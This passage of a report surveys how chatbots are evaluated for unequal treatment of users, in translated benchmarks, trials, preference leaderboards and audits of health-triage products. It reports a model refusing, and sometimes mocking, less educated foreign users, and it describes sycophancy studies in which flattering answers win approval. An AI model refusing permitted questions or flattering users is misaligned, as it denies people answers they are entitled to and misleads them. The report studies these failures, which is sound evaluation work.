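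Parallel items also miss local needs. All of *HealMed*'s questions come from English versions, so none began with a Zulu-speaking patient, who might ask whether a traditional remedy is safe with their tablets or what to do when the clinic has run out of a drug. Even a correct translation can sound unnatural. A Thai clinician told the researchers that doctors in Thailand keep many English terms because they have no standard Thai equivalents.

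The remedy is to add questions written by local patients and doctors. These will differ in difficulty between languages, so an evaluator should use them to test whether the model is good enough in each place, and use the parallel items to compare languages.

### Telling the model who the user is

A model may also treat users differently because of facts they give about themselves. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by putting a short biography before each multiple-choice question and varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can now store facts about a user and use them in later conversations, so this setup is less artificial than it seems.

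One of their experiments compared users from the United States and Iran with high and low levels of education. These are the scores on 1,000 science questions:

| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
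| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude 3 Opus clearly treated the less educated Iranian user worse. Across all the experiments, it refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a user biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking. In one refusal, it declined to tell a man from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs and suggested a subject closer to his interests, which included fishing.

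Llama's results don't fit the same explanation. It did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, so the extra text itself may have hurt its performance. A biography with no information about education or origin would have been a better control than no biography.

The wording of a biography also affects scores. With biographies of a different pair of less educated Iranian users, Claude scored about 80% on the same science questions instead of 69%. Some biographies combined facts with exaggerated broken English, so those tests can't separate the effect of what the user said from the effect of how they said it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such caricatures may have inflated the results.

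The 2024 results are weak evidence about current chatbots. The paper first appeared in June 2024 and was published in a conference journal in March 2026. MIT's February 2026 announcement, *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, refers to "leading AI models", but by then GPT-4 was nearly three years old and the other two models were almost two. Haq and Saldías came closest to repeating the test on newer models. They also found that models did worse when users stated an identity, but they varied race and nationality, not education or English proficiency.

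### Scoring the same advice with and without the user's circumstances

A model can give everyone the same answer and still put some people in danger. A plan for eating less may be sensible for most people who want to lose weight but harmful to someone recovering from anorexia. Swapping the user's identity would reveal no difference in treatment, and a grader who saw only the question and answer would see nothing wrong.

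*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) measured this problem with health and money questions based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles. OpenAI's o3 then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without the profile and once with it.

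When the grader had no profile of the user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". Once the grader knew the user's circumstances, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. For users with medium vulnerability, health advice fell to about 4, but financial advice hardly changed. Advice for users with low vulnerability scored 5 to 6.

The researchers then added one, three or five facts about the user to the question. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the score given by a grader who didn't know the person's circumstances. Using the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than the ones users said they would mention, made little difference because the two lists were nearly the same. This suggests that a few well-chosen details help but aren't enough, and that a chatbot may need to ask questions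 before it gives risky advice.

No doctor or financial adviser checked o3's scores. A grader given a profile full of serious problems may mark an answer down because the person's situation is alarming, even if the advice is as good as any chatbot could give. The two-point drop is therefore uncertain. An evaluator could have professionals write the best possible answer for each profile and check whether the grader marks those down too.

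### When adapting an answer is good service

Some differences between answers are helpful. A patient who writes in simple English may want short sentences and no jargon, and someone without a car needs different instructions for getting to a hospital.

For medical advice, a good rule is that a user's writing style may change how the model explains something, but not the facts, the urgency or the willingness to answer. For a patient with crushing chest pain, for example, a doctor could list the points every answer must include, such as calling an ambulance immediately and not driving to the hospital. The evaluator would check for those points separately from reading level. A simpler answer that includes them all serves the patient well, but one that omits the ambulance fails, however friendly or readable it is.

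The right style also depends on the task. If someone with limited vocabulary asks what a diagnosis means, plain words are probably best. If the same person asks for a letter appealing an insurer's decision, the letter shouldn't copy their vocabulary, because they came to the model for better English than their own.

A user's circumstances, unlike their spelling, can justify different advice. Someone recovering from anorexia needs a different answer about losing weight, but living in a Russian village is no reason to avoid discussing the timing of ovulation with someone. When the model can only guess at a user's circumstances from their writing, it should give the full answer in plain language and offer more detail, since many people who write poorly in English are experts in something.

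## Studies with samples of real users

Suppose a 70-year-old man with chest pain tells a chatbot only that he feels tired. The chatbot asks whether anything hurts, he mentions his chest, and it tells him to call an ambulance. He decides to wait until morning. A test that scores only the model's answer would count this as a success. A test that uses a single prewritten prompt would leave out the exchange about pain.

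Recruiting real people lets an evaluator see how members of each group word a problem, how they respond to the model's questions and what they decide. But it costs far more than running prompts, which limits how many people from each group a study can include.

### A trial with 1,298 people in Britain

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, provides the clearest evidence that users change the result. According to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, they recruited 1,298 people in Britain and used ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, chest pain during pregnancy and bloody diarrhoea. Participants had to work out what the illness might be and whether to treat it at home, see a GP, go to the emergency department or call an ambulance.

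The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever else they normally would, such as an internet search. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People with a chatbot | People without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant illness | 94.9% | 34.5% at most | 47% |
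| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | about 43% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse at identifying the illness than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do, which matters more for safety. They scored only about 13 points lower on that decision than the models did on their own, but the models weren't very good at it.

Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg finds the comparison somewhat misleading, heise reports, because people experienced with language models probably wrote the prompts for the models-alone test. This is a fair objection to the 95% figure, but experts also write most medical benchmarks, so the trial still shows how far benchmark scores can be from the results the public gets.

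All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out illnesses they didn't have. Real patients know details that a written scenario leaves out and have more reason to pay attention, but they may be frightened or in pain.

### Where the accuracy was lost

Raman and colleagues used the trial's data to split the fall into steps, changing one feature of the test at a time:

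| Test | Relevant illness identified | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' complete description, single prompt | 95% | |
| Participants' own description, single prompt | 83% | −12 points |
| Participants' full conversation with the model | 64% | −19 points |
| Participants' own conclusion | 34% | −30 points |

Raman and colleagues attribute the first 31 points to "task assumptions", such as the assumption that a patient's question resembles a doctor's. An evaluator can test these with conversations alone, and a better benchmark could include them. The other 30 points come from "outcome assumptions", in this case that the user will accept the model's answer. Testing those requires observing what people decide. The split of the 31 points into 12 and 19 depends on the order of the steps, and they warn that the numbers may not apply to other studies.

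This analysis conflicts with the simpler account in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), which attributes the fall to users' difficulty in giving the model enough context. Missing context can explain only the part of the fall that happened before the model answered. About half of the fall came from cases where a relevant illness was on the screen and the participant didn't choose it. Sumant Ranji, a hospital doctor who directs a diagnosis centre at the University of California, San Francisco, also puts some of the blame on the models. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he notes that they sometimes fixed on a single term or gave inconsistent responses to similar symptoms. A user who sees inconsistent advice has little basis for telling which part is correct.

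A German trial examined the last step without any conversation. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people how urgently a patient needed care, showed them advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but barely changed with ChatGPT's (54.8% to 54.2%). People can therefore benefit from good advice on a screen. ChatGPT's advice may have been less accurate than Ada's, or harder to turn into a decision.

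### Could the British trial have detected a gap between groups?

The accounts by heise, Ranji, and Raman and colleagues give no results by age, education or any other demographic group. They show that tests with standalone prompts greatly overstated how well the models served the public, but not whether they served some groups worse than others.

Repeating the step-by-step analysis for each group would help show what to fix. Suppose people with degrees score 40% and people without them score 25%. If the model gave both groups equally good answers during their conversations, it probably needs to explain itself more clearly. If the gap already appeared in people's first messages, the model should ask more questions.

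Such a comparison needs many people. The trial had four equal arms, with about 970 chatbot users in total. If these users were split into two equal groups and each person gave one answer, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 9 points between the groups. But a gap among chatbot users may only reflect what the two groups already knew. To find out whether the chatbot widened it, the evaluator has to subtract the gap in the control group, which had only about 325 people. This raises the smallest detectable change to about 18 points.

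The smallest detectable change is larger still when one group is a minority. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, an online trial of ChatGPT users, 17.4% of the 592 participants had limited or marginal health literacy. If the British trial had included the same share, it could have detected only a change of about 23 points or more in the gap between them and everyone else. Recruiting equal numbers from each group, as with the test cases discussed earlier, would help, but the control group would also have to be larger.

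### A trial in China that reports benefit by age

*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results by group. The trial had 2,113 participants aged 20 to 80 from 11 Chinese provinces, 59% of them from rural areas. All participants discussed their own health with P&P Care, a chatbot that runs on GPT-4o mini. Half first received short video lessons on how to start and end a conversation and manage the time.

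Assessors who didn't know which people had seen the lessons scored each conversation on a five-point scale for the person's awareness of their own health needs. The average was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without, but the gain varied between groups:

| Group | Gain from the lessons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 40 and over | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Rural | 0.53 | 0.06 |
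| Urban | 0.73 | 0.08 |

The age difference is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between rural and urban people is only about twice its standard error. It would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, since the researchers compared four pairs of groups on six measures.

The trial is evidence that a little training helped older people more than younger people. Without the lessons, the two groups had similar scores, so there is no evidence that the chatbot alone served older people worse. The result may not apply to people in their seventies, since the older group starts at 40. People who had the lessons also had longer conversations, which gave the assessors more to credit. The awareness score doesn't measure whether the chatbot's advice was right, and the trial has no breakdown by education or health literacy.

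The benefit did not appear in participants' own ratings. People who had the lessons rated their awareness at 3.79 and the others rated theirs at 3.72, a difference that chance could explain. A developer who had only asked users how well they understood their health would have concluded that the lessons had no effect.

There is little evidence on people well past 40. *Research on patient-facing chatbots based on large language models*, a systematic review, found nine studies of such chatbots in the care of older people. Most were qualitative, and none measured how well a chatbot worked in full operation.

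In *Helping the Helper* (2026), 34 people with a median age of 72 rated a model's solutions to technology problems. Those with more education were more confident that they could follow the solutions (r = 0.31, reported p < 0.001), but the study didn't check whether they could. With 34 independent people, a correlation of 0.31 would have a p-value of about 0.07, so the analysis must have counted several ratings from the same person as independent.

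### How HUMAINE compares models

The largest study by demographic group measures participants' preferences, using a method called HUMAINE. Petrova and two colleagues, who all work for Prolific, drew the 23,404 participants from the company's paid online panel. The study's 22 groups are three age bands and four ethnic groups in each of the United States and the United Kingdom, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in the United Kingdom.

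Each participant chose a topic and typed messages that went to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie on five dimensions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the model handled the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- overall preference

Age divided people most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The Mistral model mentioned in the first section, Magistral Medium, is the clearest case:

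| | Ages 18–34 | Ages 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 5th |
| United Kingdom | 2nd | 10th |

Rankings moved more across age groups than across ethnic or political groups, and the difference is probably real. Some movement in rank is noise, but the groups were of similar size, so noise should have affected all three sets of rankings about equally.

The practical importance of these age differences is less certain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and among people aged 55 and over in both countries. BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users* quotes Prolific as saying that the differences by age were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. Further down, many models were statistically indistinguishable, so a fall of several places may reflect a small change in how often people preferred the model. Reporting each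 age group's win rates beside the ranks would show how large the change was.

Older people also found it harder to choose between models. On task performance, 39% of comparisons by people aged 55 and over were ties, compared with 32% for those aged 18 to 34. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of all comparisons were ties, probably because ordinary conversations rarely test a model's safety. HUMAINE therefore provides little evidence about which model is safer for any group.

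### Weighting the votes to the population

HUMAINE recruited similar numbers from each group, so its sample doesn't match the population. To correct for this, Petrova and colleagues first estimate each model's general skill, θ, and an adjustment, u, for every age, ethnic and political group. They then calculate

population skill = θ + (1/√3) × (average u for age + average u for ethnicity + average u for politics)

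Each average weights the groups by their shares in census data. The factor 1/√3 keeps the three combined adjustments on the same scale as a single adjustment.

For a single comparison, η is the first model's skill minus the second's. The chance that the first model wins is

e^η ÷ (e^η + e^−η + ν)

where a larger ν means more ties. Suppose two models have the same general skill and 10% of their comparisons end in a tie. The first model has an age adjustment of +0.4 for people aged 18 to 34, zero for the middle group and −0.4 for people aged 55 and over. The second has no adjustments. If the three age groups make up 28%, 32% and 40% of adults, the average adjustment is 0.4 × 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.40 = −0.048.

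After weighting, the first model wins 44% of comparisons and loses 46%, so the two models look almost equal. But it wins 55% and loses 35% in the youngest group, and wins 35% and loses 55% in the oldest. The weighted figures are right for the population as a whole, but they don't show that the youngest and oldest groups prefer different models.

The method also assumes that effects add up, so that being over 55 changes preferences the same way for every ethnic group. The researchers checked this with tie rates and found that combinations of attributes explained between 7% and 50% of the variation. Some of that is noise, since one combination, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 observations. HUMAINE has no groups for gender, education or income, so the weighting can't correct for an excess of graduates within an age band.

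### When people prefer a worse answer

People often can't tell when an answer is wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians check a model's answers to 150 patients' questions, then showed some of the answers to members of the public. Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as answers from real doctors, and said they were likely to follow the low-accuracy advice. The model is old, but readers still have the same difficulty with confident wrong answers.

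Users can also rate a model lower for correcting them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy above agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, this version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Yet people who discussed policy questions with the more accurate version rated it less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy than people who used the ordinary version rated theirs. The accuracy test used separate factual questions, so participants were marking down the behaviour that made the model more accurate on those questions, not choosing wrong answers over right ones.

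*DSArena* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, in which people chose between two data analyses by AI agents. In 37 cases, grading models agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. People chose the more correct report in 15 of them (40.5%). With so few cases, the true share could be from about 25% to 58%, so people may have had no preference.

HUMAINE's later results fit this pattern. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sol, a model for difficult reasoning, ranked 38th of the 54 models covered by July 2026. About four in ten votes on task performance were ties, because most models can handle everyday questions. People then chose by how the conversation felt, and many found Sol's answers too brief.

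None of this shows that one group is more easily misled than another. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, and no personal trait significantly changed the size of the effect. Groups may still differ in how much they value length, warmth or plain words. If older people preferred a model that missed more of their urgent symptoms, that model would rank first for them in a preference study. Evaluators should therefore have experts grade a random sample of each group's conversations and report those grades alongside the users' votes.

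### Who is missing from paid online panels

The participants in Kopka and colleagues' trial also came from Prolific. Their average age was 31, and 55% had a university degree. They earned €0.53 for about four minutes' work, plus €0.06 if their final answer was right. Someone deciding whether to call an ambulance for a parent has much more at stake and may read the advice more carefully.

Stratified recruitment can correct a panel's age mix, but it can't make the older people who join typical of their age group. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans aged 18 to 29 have used ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 or over. A 75-year-old who takes online surveys for money is probably more comfortable with chatbots than most people her age, so giving her answers more weight would make them represent more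 people who are unlike her in this respect.

This is a smaller problem for a study of people who already use chatbots, since they are online too, but it is serious if a health service plans to make a chatbot everyone's first point of contact.

Panels also miss people who are too ill to take part, such as those in intensive care or with advanced dementia. Recruiting in person doesn't solve this by itself. Li and colleagues, for example, excluded people with psychological disorders or any condition that might interfere with communication. A study can include some of these people by recruiting through hospitals and carers, and by testing how carers use the chatbot on a patient's behalf.

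Samples can also underrepresent people with low health literacy. *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language medical summaries, acknowledges that its participants may have been more health-literate than the general population. If the people who struggle most with medical text don't take part, a study will underestimate how many users misunderstand a model.

Online studies need checks on data quality, but these checks can make the sample less representative. The trial of ChatGPT users excluded 27 of 619 people for failing its fraud checks. HUMAINE used a model to flag low-effort messages, such as single words, and removed people after three warnings. This affected fewer than 1.6% of participants, but someone who struggles to write English may also send very short messages. Researchers should report how many people they removed from each group and have a person review a sample of the removals.

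Li and colleagues recruited through local teams who spoke the regional dialects and contacted people directly. In an early pilot, 12 of 20 patients preferred speaking to typing, so the researchers added speech recognition. In another, only four of ten people in mountainous areas completed a consultation, because of poor connections. The researchers would probably have missed both problems if they had tested the chatbot only on people used to typing answers to online surveys.

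## Audits and usage data from products in use

A product built on a language model may add hidden instructions, a memory of earlier conversations and safety warnings, and its maker can change any of these quickly. Outside researchers can audit the live product by entering prepared cases and checking the answers. Anyone with access to the logs can instead analyse the requests that real users sent.

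Anyone with an account can run an audit, but an auditor doesn't know who uses the product or what they ask. The developer knows what people ask, though often not their age, race or income, and it decides what to publish. A hospital that gives its staff an AI tool may be able to link the tool's output to patients' records.

Audits measure how often a product fails on a given kind of message, but only traffic data can show how often each group sends such messages. Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot misjudges 80% of asthma attacks, whoever the patient is. If 2 in 10,000 messages from one group describe an asthma attack and 8 in 10,000 from another do, the second group gets four times as many dangerous answers per message.

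### 960 answers from ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that gives health advice to the public, on January 7, 2026, and researchers began testing it two days later. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes their study, published in *Nature Medicine* that February, as the product's first independent safety evaluation.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, started with 30 medical situations. They wrote each one in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as lab results, which gave 60 vignettes. They then made 16 variants of every vignette by combining four details:

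- The patient was Black, or the prompt didn't mention race.
- The patient was a man or a woman.
- A friend or relative had played down the symptoms, or nobody had.
- The patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as having no insurance, or didn't.

Five team members entered the 960 prompts on the website, each in a new conversation. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four urgency levels. Three physicians had already set the right answers from clinical guidelines. For half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and for the other half they accepted only one. These are the results for the vignettes with a single right answer:

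| Right answer | Vignettes | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The headline finding was that the product under-triaged 52% of emergencies. It also sent most people with minor problems to a doctor. It over-triaged these cases 95% of the time when the prompt included only symptoms, compared with 34% when the prompt also included measurements.

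### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The four emergency vignettes describe only two patients. One is a 36-year-old whose asthma attack has lasted 12 hours despite repeated use of an inhaler. The other is a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged them this often:

| | With measurements | Symptoms and history only |
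|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asthma therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In the reviews that *Nature Medicine* published with the paper, one referee objected that four vignettes were few for such a major claim. The referee later added that the product "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if most of the variations don't affect its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that they had not tested 960 independent clinical scenarios. This is an extreme case of the design effect described earlier.

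The researchers had also tested four textbook emergencies in response to the first round of reviews: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Across all six illnesses, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 emergency answers, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is a good estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general, because the researchers didn't choose the illnesses at random from those people ask about.

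Ramaswamy and colleagues defended the finding by arguing that the failures were unambiguous and could cause serious harm. In the asthma case, the product's response mentioned that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The researchers suggest that the product recognises classic emergencies but misses those where the danger lies in how the illness is developing. This explanation fits their results but is based on two illnesses, and they acknowledge in the final paper that other conditions of this kind remain untested.

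### What the audit found about race and sex

The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex. For under-triage, they used the 14 vignettes whose single right answer was an emergency visit or a doctor within 24–48 hours. For the 30 vignettes with two acceptable answers, they counted how often the recommendation differed from the one in the baseline version:

| | Race not mentioned | Black | Men | Women |
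|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triaged | 16 of 112 | 19 of 112 | 16 of 112 | 19 of 112 |
| Recommendation changed | 23 of 240 | 17 of 240 | 18 of 240 | 22 of 240 |

The odds ratio for under-triage of Black patients was 1.96, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 7.53. If a patient of unstated race had a 14% chance of under-triage, a Black patient's chance could be anywhere from about 8% to 55% under that interval. The result for women was identical. When a referee called the lack of effect notable, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the interval did not rule out clinically meaningful under-triage of Black patients.

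The test was even weaker than the interval suggests, because most of the cases could show little difference by race. The product under-triaged the asthma patient nearly every time and almost never under-triaged the patients who needed a doctor within 24–48 hours. Its answers varied more in the diabetes case with measurements, where five of 16 under-triaged the patient. The paper's supplement quotes all five, and four were to Black patients.

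The diabetes case accounts for the whole difference between 16 and 19. Three of its eight matched pairs had different answers, and in all three only the Black patient was under-triaged. If race made no difference, three differing pairs would all go the same way a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). The case is worth running a few hundred more times to see whether the pattern holds.

An audit looking for bias should include many cases near the boundary between two urgency levels, where a small influence can change the recommendation. The vignettes with two acceptable answers partly served this purpose. In those vignettes, a friend or relative who played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, so the design could detect a large effect. But the count includes changes in either direction, so two groups could have the same number of changes even if one group's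 were mostly towards less urgent care.

### The same cases in other formats

OpenAI welcomed independent research but told the British medical publication Pulse that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. That is a fair description of the prompts, which told the model to answer with a single letter even if it would normally ask questions. But the objection doesn't show that the product does better in ordinary use, and OpenAI has the conversations needed to check.

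Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered by giving the baseline versions of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied whether the prompt kept the original wording or was phrased as a patient might write it, and whether the model replied with a letter or in its own words. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the free-text answers, including their own, into urgency levels.

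| Wording | Answer | Acceptable, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free | 78.7% | 50.0% |

With patient-style wording and free-form answers, every miss was advice scored as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to seek care the same day and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a ketone test came back high. Across all the vignettes, about 60% of the free-form answers to patient-style prompts depended on something the patient would have to check or report, and a test that ends after one message can't show what the model would have said next.

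The correct answers are also disputed. The physician who checked a sample of the free answers didn't think the asthma patient necessarily needed an emergency department. This is one doctor's opinion against that of three who worked from guidelines, but most of the original misses came from the asthma case.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, since real patients give less organised information. The replication provides little support for this. Patient-style wording slightly improved accuracy when the model answered with a letter and slightly reduced it when it did not. But the rewritten prompts kept every fact, while real patients leave some out, as the British trial in the previous section showed.

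Tests that compare groups should use the same format for every group, then be repeated in another format. Changing only the format shifted under-triage of the emergencies by 33 points, while the original audit found a difference of under 3 points between Black patients and those of unstated race. The replication on the 60 vignettes didn't vary race or sex, so it can't show whether either matters.

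Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models directly because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region. A test of this kind misses whatever the product adds, such as the banner ChatGPT Health can display with a link to a suicide crisis line. Ramaswamy's team tested the live product with 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, using 16 variants of each, and the banner appeared for only four of the vignettes. For one of the four, it appeared all 16 times, but never when the prompt also included normal lab results.

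According to Mount Sinai, the team plans to test later versions on children's care and in languages other than English.

### Heart attacks in men and women on three symptom checkers

A symptom checker asks about a person's symptoms and lists possible causes. *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers* (Khan and Paasche-Orlow, 2026) compared the answers that three of these products gave to "John" and "Jane", who were both in their forties and had the same symptoms. The products were Ada, which asks follow-up questions; Isabel, which returns a ranked list; and Docus, which generates text.

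They used four cases. Two described acute coronary syndrome, a term that covers heart attacks and unstable angina, in which the heart's blood supply suddenly falls. One of these patients had chest pressure and the other had fatigue, jaw ache and back pain instead, a pattern more often associated with women. The other cases were a blood clot in the lung and a panic attack. The table shows where each product placed the dangerous condition, with John's result first:

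| Case | Isabel | Docus | Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, with chest pressure | 1st / 3rd | High / high | 1st, 50% / 1st, 40% |
| Heart, without chest pressure | 3rd / 1st | High / moderate | 3rd, 6% / 5th, 3% |
| Clot in the lung | 2nd / 2nd | 2nd / 1st | 1st, 30% / 3rd, 10% |

In the heart cases, the Isabel and Ada results are for a heart attack, and the Docus results are for acute coronary syndrome. In the chest pressure case, Ada also gave unstable angina a probability of 8% for John and 10% for Jane, which partly offset Jane's lower probability of a heart attack.

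The products gave the dangerous condition a higher rank or probability for John in five of the nine comparisons and for Jane in two, with no difference in the other two. If the products treated men and women alike on average, a split at least as uneven as five to two would still happen by chance 45% of the time.

Khan and Paasche-Orlow ran each combination only once, 24 runs in all, and always entered John first. If Docus sometimes returns "high" and sometimes "moderate" for the same person, an evaluator can't tell from one run each whether Jane's sex made the difference. They rightly describe their findings as hypothesis-generating. If Docus returned "high" in 90% of John's runs and 70% of Jane's, an evaluator would need about 60 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Alternating who was entered first would also rule out entry order as an explanation.

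A lower probability for Jane isn't necessarily a mistake either. Heart attacks are less common in women in their forties than in men of that age, so the same symptoms can mean a somewhat lower risk. Khan and Paasche-Orlow argue that the advice should depend on whether a person's absolute risk is high enough to need urgent care. By that standard, 40% and 50% call for the same response. In the case without chest pressure, Ada gave heart attack the same emergency label for both patients but listed it lower for Jane.

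The Docus explanations are harder to defend. The explanation for John was that heart problems can cause jaw and back pain "especially in males", and for Jane it was that they can present atypically "especially in women". Docus then rated the condition as less likely for Jane and described prompt evaluation as "important" for her, but immediate attention as "crucial" for John. A user would see only one of these reports and have no reason to doubt the explanation.

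Comparing John with Jane can also distract from failures that affect both. In the case that described a panic attack, Isabel ranked panic attack 18th out of 22 possibilities for both of them.

### User names in real ChatGPT requests

Unlike auditors, who have to invent their test cases, a developer can use the requests people really make. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) examines whether a user's name affects ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT can learn and remember a name when, for example, a user asks for help with an email.

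The method was an identity swap applied to real traffic:

1. Take a request that a user sent to ChatGPT.
2. Generate answers to it as if the user had different names, such as John and Amanda.
3. Have GPT-4o compare the answers, without telling it which name produced which, and judge whether the difference reflects a harmful stereotype.
4. Repeat this across a very large number of requests and calculate the rate for each type of task.

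The researchers protected users' privacy by having GPT-4o analyze the private conversations and report only overall trends. To check its ratings, they had people rate a separate set of public chats. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes, but less often for racial and ethnic ones.

OpenAI found no difference in the overall quality of answers, including their accuracy, between names associated with different genders or races. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas with older models. They were most common in long, open-ended answers, and the request "Write a story" produced them at the highest rate of any prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate of the six models, and the newer ones stayed below 1% on every task.

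GPT-4o also detected occasional differences in tone, detail and complexity of language. Stories for users with female-sounding names more often had female main characters, a difference that some users might like and others might not. OpenAI counted such differences separately from harmful stereotypes.

Real traffic makes it possible to measure stereotyped answers that occur only once in 1,000 requests. An evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one, so a test with 60 vignettes will probably miss them. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 stereotyped answers per million requests.

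The figures for race are less reliable than those for gender. GPT-4o flagged fewer racial stereotypes, but it may have missed many. Because of the privacy protection, the research team also did not compare its ratings of private conversations with human ratings. Its accuracy on public chats may not carry over to private ones, since people may discuss different things in private.

### What a name can't reveal

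A name can suggest gender or ethnic background, and sometimes age, because names go in and out of fashion. It gives little information about education, income, disability or health. OpenAI's study used names common in the United States and covered two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, mostly in English conversations.

The bigger limitation, which every identity swap shares, is that the study measured whether "Amanda" and "John" get different answers to the same question, but not whether real women and men get equally good answers to their own questions. Swapping names also leaves the user's wording the same, so it can't reveal worse answers to people who write in a dialect or a second language.

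A developer could look for such gaps by asking a random sample of users for their age, education and first language, and for permission to have experts grade some of their conversations. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, but the experts would at least be grading answers to questions that each group actually asked.

OpenAI made the name test part of its standard evaluations, and the system card for GPT-5.6, the document that reports the model's test results, has a section on it called "First-Person Fairness Evaluation". In an August 2026 update to the model, OpenAI also included its first evaluations dedicated to users under 18. These check the model's behaviour against safety standards written for teenagers, not whether teenagers get answers as accurate as adults do.

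OpenAI also published the instructions that gave ChatGPT a user's name, so outside researchers can run similar tests on public conversations. They would need OpenAI's data to reproduce the rates for private traffic.

### How a hospital could check a tool it uses

None of these studies measured outcomes for real people in any demographic group. The patients in both audits were invented. When the editors of *Nature Medicine* asked for data on actual use of ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that none were available for their evaluation. OpenAI's study compared newly generated answers and didn't examine what users did after reading them. Khan and Paasche-Orlow say their audit can't show whether a lower ranking makes a woman less likely to seek care.

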